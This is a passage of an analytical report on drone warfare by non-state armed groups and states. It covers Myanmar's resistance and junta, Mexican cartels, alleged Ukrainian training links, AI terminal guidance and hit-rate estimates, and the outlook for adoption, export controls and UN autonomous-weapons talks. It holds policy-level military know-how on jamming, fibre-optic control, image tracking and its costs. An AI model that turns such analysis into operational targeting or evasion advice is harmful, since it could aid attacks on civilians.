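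Even if the shield had been finished, it might soon have become outdated. Its first stage relied partly on jamming, and Mendoza says all of Colombia's existing anti-drone systems work by radio and so have no effect on fibre-optic drones.

### Myanmar's resistance and its improvised air force

Myanmar's military overthrew the elected government on 1 February 2021. New armed groups, generally called People's Defence Forces, formed to fight it alongside ethnic armies that had been in revolt for decades. ACLED's *The war from the sky* (2025), which combines conflict data with 17 interviews, dates the resistance's first reported use of drones, in the central region of Sagaing, to December 2021, two months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

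Myanmar's resistance fighters largely taught themselves to use drones. *How Myanmar's War Became the World's Second Biggest Drone Fight* (Arnold, 2026) describes young people from the cities who had fled the crackdown on protests and learned from online videos and downloaded manuals. Some people already knew how to fly drones because Chinese agricultural models were in use in Myanmar before the war. Resistance groups bought more drones online and brought them across the Chinese and Thai borders. Specialist units such as Federal Wings formed within the resistance, and one group, Shar Htoo Waw, trained others.

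These drones mostly dropped bombs. In late 2023 three ethnic armies used them on a larger scale than before in Operation 1027, an offensive that drove the military out of much of northern Shan State. Arnold estimates that the attackers dropped more than 20,000 bombs. ACLED counts just over 2,100 drone strike events by resistance groups from December 2021 to mid-2025. The two figures are compatible because a single event can include many bombs and ACLED leaves out strikes made during battles.

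Myanmar's resistance was already attacking with drones before the full-scale war in Ukraine began, and Arnold's account of how it learned fits better with independent development than with copying. Narang (2025), a retired Indian brigadier, instead attributes the resistance's victories in 2023 and 2024 to "Ukrainian tactics" with cheap Chinese drones. The methods are somewhat similar, since a farm drone loaded with mortar rounds does much the same job as Ukraine's Vampire bomber. The fighters may also have picked up refinements from Ukrainian footage later.

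FPV drones came later, and their first use is hard to date. ACLED noted in July 2025 that resistance groups had added first-person-view equipment to some of their drones. Stratsea cites the Kachin Independence Army's downing of a military Mi-17 helicopter in May 2025 as a successful use of FPV drones. By February 2026, a volunteer group in Chin State was reporting dozens of FPV missions, according to Chinland Guardian's *Women drone unit steps up FPV strikes in Falam township* (2026). Imitation is the most likely explanation for the groups' use of FPV drones, as it is for JNIM's in the Sahel.

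Narang wrote in August 2025 that the resistance had adopted fibre-optic drones to get round the military's jammers, but Arnold found no such shift even by the end of that year. Horsey, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones*, mention fibre-optic control as part of the war's cycle of innovation but do not say which side had it. Some groups may have tried a few such drones, which would fit Narang's description without being the general change Arnold was looking for.

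### How Myanmar's army caught up

Myanmar's military had carried out a drone strike as early as 2020, but it saw little use for cheap drones because it had jets and helicopters. It reconsidered after its losses in Operation 1027. By late 2024 it had stable control of only 21% of the country, according to a BBC estimate that Arnold cites.

In 2024 Myanmar's army bought 2,000 to 3,000 agricultural drones from China, added FPV models and set up a Directorate of Drone Warfare to train its units. It learned from its allies and may also have copied its opponents. Resistance members told ACLED that one-way drones the army used near the Thai border in October 2024 had the same design as their own, but ACLED cautions that both sides may have worked from the same outside plans.

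The army also made the resistance's drones less useful and harder to replace. It put better jammers in almost all of its major bases, and one small group in Sagaing went back to fighting on the ground after losing seven drones to jamming. In September 2024 the junta asked China to stop exports of drones and parts to the resistance, and according to Arnold, China began restricting these exports in November. An agricultural drone that cost about $3,000 in 2023 cost about $6,250 by 2025, though this was partly because of inflation and a falling currency.

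The junta then overtook the resistance in drone attacks. Myanmar Peace Monitor's *Junta Drone Strikes Continue to Rise Across Myanmar* (2026) attributes 40 of the 55 drone strike events in its count to 25 February 2026 to the junta and 12 to the People's Defence Forces. The army now uses the newer types too. Burma News International's *Junta launches suicide drone attacks on villages in Mawkmai* quotes a warning that the army and an allied militia were flying Chinese-made FPV drones controlled by cable. Karen News' *Myanmar Junta Deploys FPV Suicide Drones South of Myawaddy Following Frontline Losses* (2026) reports that resistance officials said in November 2026 that troops near the Thai border had turned to FPV drones after stray artillery shells landed in Thailand and Bangkok protested.

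The resistance's lead in drones therefore lasted about three years, and it lost that lead much faster than the land the drones had helped it win. By August 2025 the army had retaken several towns and reopened some highways, but it had not retaken most of the towns or the large rural areas that had fallen the year before. In October 2025, Horsey and colleagues judged that the army had reduced the rebels' advantage but not eliminated it. Some of the ethnic armies are adapting too. In September 2026, according to Burma News International's *Arakan Army Uses Electronic Warfare to Neutralize Junta Drones in Magway Region*, the Arakan Army was using electronic warfare to bring down drones carrying food and ammunition to a besieged base.

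Other governments may find it hard to repeat the Myanmar army's recovery. The army had a powerful ally that made the drones both sides used and could restrict the supply to the army's opponents. Colombia has no comparable control over the drones and parts its armed groups buy.

### Myanmar's links to the war in Ukraine

The most plausible link to the war in Ukraine is Russia's support for Myanmar's army. Russia has supplied surveillance drones and jammers, and Arnold thinks it likely that Russian advisers in the country are helping with drone tactics, including FPV attacks. The two armies practised anti-drone warfare together in July 2026, according to Burma News International's *Myanmar-Russia joint military drills signal need for resistance forces to stay alert*. Arnold acknowledges that it is unclear how much battlefield experience Russia is passing on, or how. Any direct transfer in this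 case would be to a state rather than an armed group.

Indian investigators allege a second link, this time to the resistance. On 13 March 2026 they arrested six Ukrainians and an American at Indian airports. At a hearing three days later, DW reports, prosecutors accused them of training armed groups based in Myanmar in drone warfare and of illegally importing large consignments of drones from Europe through India. According to the charge sheet, the seven entered India on tourist visas in December 2025 and crossed the border to a camp in Myanmar.

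The charges filed in September, however, covered only illegal entry, stay and movement. The investigators did not invoke the anti-terrorism law under which they had opened the case, and said they needed more time to establish the facts, according to The Pioneer's *NIA files chargesheet against Van Dyke, others* (2026). Ukraine calls the allegations baseless, as IANS's *'Black ops’ links in Myanmar conflict, Ukraine denies allegations* reports.

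The allegation is specific about dates, people and places, but no court has tested it. The Chin group that reported its FPV missions in February 2026 operates in the part of Myanmar next to Mizoram, the Indian state through which the accused allegedly travelled. This at most suggests a connection, because the group said it had expanded its FPV programme in response to an army offensive. Even if the investigators are right, the training began four years after the resistance's first drone attack and more than a year after the resistance had started to lose its lead, so it could have improved the resistance's drone units but had no part in creating them.

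### Mexico's cartels

Mexican criminal groups began using drones in the early 2010s, mainly for smuggling, according to GNET's *From Kyiv to Culiacán* (2026). The Wall Street Journal's *The Deadly Drone War Terrorizing Colombia* (2026) reports that ACLED first recorded them using armed drones in 2021. As in Myanmar, the attacks began before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Groups such as the Jalisco New Generation Cartel and the Sinaloa Cartel now routinely use armed drones against rivals, police and civilians, though Colombia has overtaken Mexico in the number of attacks.

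Claims that cartel members have trained in Ukraine are much less certain. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, cites "growing evidence" that the cartels are learning Ukrainian tactics online, but says only that their members "may also be seeking" combat experience. The Ukrainian investigation reported in 2025 is no stronger as evidence here than it is for Colombia. A cartel with money and years of practice at modifying drones could also learn a great deal from published footage without sending anyone abroad.

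ACLED's 2021 date covers armed drones of any kind, so it doesn't show when the cartels adopted FPV drones or how widely they use them. It is plausible that Mexican groups copy Ukrainian methods they find online, but the public evidence for direct transfer is weaker than in Colombia, where a Ukrainian official has at least confirmed that men with criminal links tried to enlist.

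## Autonomous terminal guidance and whether armed groups will adopt it

Armed groups in Africa, Asia and Latin America took up FPV drones within about three years of their mass use in Ukraine. Both armies in that war have since added software that automates part of the piloting. If armed groups adopted this software too, they might hit more targets with fewer drones and less practice. But the software has a mixed record, and many of the claims for it come from the companies that make it.

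### What the person still decides

People use "autonomous drone" for several kinds of system, which differ in what the person still decides. The pilot of an ordinary FPV drone picks the target and steers into it. With terminal guidance, the pilot still picks the particular vehicle or dugout, but software flies the last stretch. With autonomous target selection, software also picks the target, and the person makes only broader choices, such as where to send the drone and what kinds of object it may attack.

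Drones in a true swarm exchange information and divide up the work, but a person may still approve every target. Ukrainian forces had tried swarming only in small experiments by early 2025, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. By the middle of that year they had flown more than a hundred missions with software that lets a group of drones determine which one strikes first, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*. The FLA's drones at Gao, which people flew, were not a swarm in this sense.

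Outsiders can rarely check how much a person, rather than software, decided. Both armies say that a commander chooses among the options their battlefield software presents. Marina Miron of King's College London said in an Al Jazeera report, reprinted as Dominican Republic Post's *Attacks will be fully autonomous* (2026), that it is "impossible to find out" how far this is true. She also said that commanders under pressure often do what the software suggests, so even a real approval may involve little independent judgment.

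### How image tracking works and how it fails

The pilot flies by video until the target is in view, then marks it on the screen. Software on the drone stores the target's appearance, looks for it in each new frame and corrects the flight path to stay on course. The camera and computer are on board, so the drone can carry on after jamming or a hill cuts the radio link.

The pilot still needs that link until marking the target. *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, therefore goes too far in calling AI-guided drones "immune" to jamming, at least where the operator picks the target by radio. In 2024 the head of a Ukrainian drone company complained that Russian jammers along the front line made it hard to stay connected to drones after launch, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here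 Yet* (2025).

Tracking software compares images, so it can lose a target behind trees or switch to something that looks similar. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment into a pile of debris. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a Ukrainian drone unit, told Euromaidan Press that software that recognises types of object can mistake a puddle with a metallic shine for a vehicle.

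Even a drone that tracks its target well is not very precise. Operators told Bondar to expect a hit somewhere on a tank, though not necessarily at its weakest point. Once the link fails, nobody can call the drone off if the pilot has marked the wrong vehicle or a civilian walks up to the target.

### Hit rates in Ukraine, 2024 to 2026

Ukrainian units first used AI-guided FPV drones on a large scale in March 2024 but had largely lost interest by June. Viktor Sakharchuk, whose company makes guidance systems, told Euromaidan Press that another firm had sold cheap kits that worked badly and came without training. He had a commercial reason to blame a competitor. Official purchases were also small. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that year, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built.

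Bondar's CSIS study estimates that guidance software raises the hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. These figures come from Bondar's interviews with Ukrainian military organisations and companies, not from a trial. The study describes the gain as three- to fourfold, but the midpoints of its ranges, 15% and 75%, imply a fivefold gain. It also says that highly skilled pilots hit 30–50% of the time without the software, which is consistent with the 43% that Jajcay recorded. For these pilots, the gain would be closer to double.

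Two other reports may add little independent evidence. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025) says that one or two guided drones can do the work of eight or nine, but it takes the claim from Bondar. Defense One (2026) cites a Ukrainian manufacturer who says its product makes a hit four times more likely. Bondar had interviewed the same company, so its estimate and Bondar's may have a common origin.

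In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War found that neither army was using AI drones at scale. Both had turned to fibre-optic drones while the software matured. One Ukrainian developer, after almost two years of testing, called the technology "raw" and said that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. A few months earlier, Bondar had put the average recognition range in combat at 1 kilometre. Better cameras or larger targets might explain the difference, but some of her interviewees had products to sell and may have overstated the range.

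Pilots' complaints in mid-2025 were similar. Bohdan, a pilot with Ukraine's 110th Brigade, said the system his unit tested performed poorly against vehicles moving over uneven ground. Volkov found such systems most useful when a target was already burning and easy to see. Lyuba Shipovich, who runs a Ukrainian drone training project, said they worked best against fixed targets 40 to 120 kilometres away. The pilots' accounts are more credible than the makers' because pilots had no product to promote, but they cover only a few units.

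By July 2026 Axe described terminal guidance as widespread, first on FPV drones from 2025 and then on longer-range aircraft in 2026. This is compatible with the Institute's finding if most of the growth came after June 2025. The largest reported number is for the Hornet, an American-designed one-way drone that looks like a small aeroplane and flies more than 200 kilometres. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that Ukraine used over 10,000 in the three months to early September, most with AI guidance. The total and the claim about AI guidance both come from one unnamed defence source.

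Independent counts also show that the campaign grew. RSIS reports that analysts identified 130 mid-range strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026. The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026) reports that the Centre for Information Resilience, which verifies footage, tracked attacks on nearly 80 Russian air-defence and jamming systems in March and April, a 300% increase. Neither count includes drones that missed, so they can't be used to calculate a hit rate. The Kyiv Independent's experts also credit better tactics and Russia's loss of satellite internet. There is good evidence that Ukraine uses guidance widely, but the 70–80% hit rate still rests on interviews.

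### Russian drones that choose their own targets

Russia appears to have gone beyond terminal guidance. In May 2025 a Ukrainian specialist saw Russian drones flying in a group of six, with coloured wings so that they could recognise one another. According to the Institute for the Study of War, they reportedly selected targets without an operator's approval. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, partly because intercepted examples lacked the equipment an operator would need to control them. However, Euromaidan Press reports that what seem to be the same drones carried a mobile-data modem, which might have allowed some control. Russia may have equipped different batches differently.

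The best-documented case is an attack in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 that killed three civilians. Kramer (2026), in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that people programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where it selected its exact target, most likely propane tanks. It crashed into a wall before reaching them.

The drone probably selected its targets autonomously, but within narrow limits, since people had chosen the petrol station and the kinds of target. Ukrainian investigators found an onboard computer in the wreckage and no antenna. The manufacturer identified the computer from photographs, but a drone that only tracks a marked target could carry the same device. The missing antenna is better evidence, and so is the code, which investigators say listed the types of object the drone was trained to attack.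 Only Ukrainian officials have described that code. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) and the Al Jazeera report both rely on Kramer's account, so they don't corroborate it.

The evidence for later attacks is thinner. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that drones with autonomous guidance struck Kyiv on 2 December and that some Russian designs can select targets, but does not report that the drones over Kyiv selected theirs. Kramer reports that Ukraine has also tested self-targeting systems. It is unclear whether the Hornet is one. A Janes reference work describes it as able to detect and engage targets autonomously, while The Kyiv Independent calls it semi-autonomous.

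### What a higher hit rate would mean for 25 drones

If an armed group launched 25 drones, as the FLA did at Gao, about 4 would reach their targets at a 15% hit rate without the software (25 × 0.15 = 3.75), and about 19 would at a 75% hit rate with it (25 × 0.75 = 18.75). Without the software, the group would need 125 drones to get the same 19 hits. Needing a fifth as many drones would matter a great deal to groups that are short of them, as those in the Sahel probably are.

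In a smaller attack with three drones, the chance of at least one hit would rise from 39% to 98%, assuming that one drone's failure doesn't make another's more likely.

The gain would probably be smaller outside Ukraine, because the 15% hit rate partly reflects heavy jamming. Without jamming, Jajcay's team would have hit with roughly 62% of its drones, or 15 or 16 out of 25, and the software would add only about three hits. Many Sahelian pilots are presumably less skilled than Jajcay's team, so their gain would fall somewhere between these two cases.

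The 75% figure may not hold elsewhere either, since Ukrainian crews have developers who visit the front and fix what fails. Guidance also does not protect a drone from being shot down. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* cites a RUSI finding that only about a tenth of Ukraine's long-range drones reach well-defended sites. Few sites in the Sahel have defences like that, though Gao had a missile system.

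### The "lock" in the FLA's footage

Lyammouri and Milnes write that the FLA's videos show operators "adjusting the lock" after a first hit to strike a moving target again. A lock often means software is tracking a target, so the phrase could suggest the group already has terminal guidance.

They probably mean that the pilot kept the target in view. They treat the second strike as a sign of "significant operator skill", which would be odd if software had steered the drone. They also use "visual terminal guidance" for camera-guided drones in general, including ordinary FPV drones that a person flies into the target. They don't report tracking software in any of their 245 incidents.

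The footage is therefore evidence of good piloting, but it neither confirms nor rules out that any Sahelian group has terminal guidance, because a skilled pilot's video can look similar to a tracker's. A captured drone with the software on board would be much better evidence, as it was in Zaporizhzhia. Hezbollah and other groups with richer sponsors could be further ahead than any in the Sahel.

### Will armed groups adopt terminal guidance?

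The argument that armed groups will adopt autonomous terminal guidance has four premises: they need it, they can obtain it, they would find it better than a fibre-optic cable, and they could operate and maintain it.

It is doubtful that armed groups need autonomous terminal guidance where defenders do little jamming. Ukraine developed it largely to overcome jamming, which drone pilots in the Sahel rarely face. The need is greater in Myanmar and Colombia, where the armies jam drones.

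But guidance also makes up for a lack of skill. According to Bondar's CSIS study, soldiers can learn to use it in 30 minutes to a day, while manual FPV flying takes months to master. A group with few good pilots would benefit even if nobody jammed its drones. A group that prefers dropping munitions from drones, as JNIM does, would benefit much less, because this software steers the drone itself into the target.

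Some form of tracking should not be very hard to obtain. Consumer drones could follow athletes by camera a decade ago, and Ukrainian developers build on image-recognition software that anyone can download. Max Makarchuk, head of AI at Ukraine's defence technology agency Brave1, put the cost of simple AI targeting at about $150 per drone. AI tools may also reduce the expertise needed. *How AI is fighting in the war in Ukraine* (Poda, 2026) cites a report by the AI company Anthropic that Russian operators have handed weapons work to AI agents.

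Making the software work reliably in combat is much harder. Ukrainian soldiers gave up on the cheap kits of 2024 within months, and they had far more technical help than most armed groups. Capturing a finished system may not help, because Ukrainian makers encrypt their software and at least one system needs a code before each mission. But the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia had no such encryption. A state sponsor would be the quickest source. The FLA has had Ukrainian trainers, but Ukraine has a strong reason to keep its best software away from a battlefield where Russians could recover it.

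The comparison with fibre-optic control is the weakest part of the argument. Cable has become expensive. The Kyiv Independent reports that a 50-kilometre spool rose from about $300 to $2,500, while a whole radio-controlled FPV drone can cost $350. The prices 404 Media reported rose only two and a half times, so the size of the increase is uncertain. But a cable needs no image-recognition software, and the pilot stays in control until impact. In 2025, Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's AI committee, judged fibre optics "far more effective" than AI targeting.

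The FLA reportedly has fibre-optic drones already. Lyammouri and Milnes list the four changes in the groups' methods they consider most likely, and none involves guidance software. A group that faces jamming will therefore probably try cable first. But cable doesn't make a drone easier to fly, so a group short of pilots would still have a reason to want the software.

More ambitious systems need more maintenance. Software that recognises vehicle types needs a steady supply of new images, because opponents change their camouflage and decoys. One Ukrainian company told Bondar that fitting its system to a new drone model could take up to a month, which would be a burden for a group that flies whatever it can buy. A simple tracker that follows whatever the pilot marks needs much less upkeep. It would also stay useful for longer against armies that rarely change their defences.

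Limited adoption is therefore plausible within a few years, most likely by a group with outside help that puts simple trackers on some of its drones. Autonomous target selection is less likely to spread soon, because it needs more data and testing and would solve few of these groups' problems.

### Export controls and the UN talks

Controls on parts have had little success against Russia. The manufacturer of the computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone doesn't sell it in Russia, but told Kramer that it is widely available from resellers. An armed group has fewer buyers and less money than Russia, but it needs far fewer parts, and small orders are harder to notice. Restrictions on whole drones may work better, as China's did against Myanmar's resistance, because guidance software is useless without drones to carry it. Encryption can protect new military software, but not the image-recognition programs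 that are already public.

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to write the text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, thinks hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones could plausibly be operating on a battlefield within the next few years, so they may be in use before the rules are in place.

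Governments and experts also disagree about what to forbid. The Red Cross opposes AI weapons that operate without human control, because they leave software to determine who is a lawful target. Some experts reply that a drone that can examine a target before striking is safer than a shell that can't.

Even strict rules might not cover the technology that armed groups are most likely to adopt. The US Defense Department defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Under a similar UN definition, the rules would not cover a drone that follows a target its pilot has marked.

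Armed groups are also not part of the talks and have little reason to follow any rules that come out of them. The rules could still affect them indirectly if states agreed not to supply such weapons to anyone who would use them without human control. But that would be hard to enforce, because a government that denies supporting armed groups, as Ukraine does, is unlikely to declare any software it gives them.
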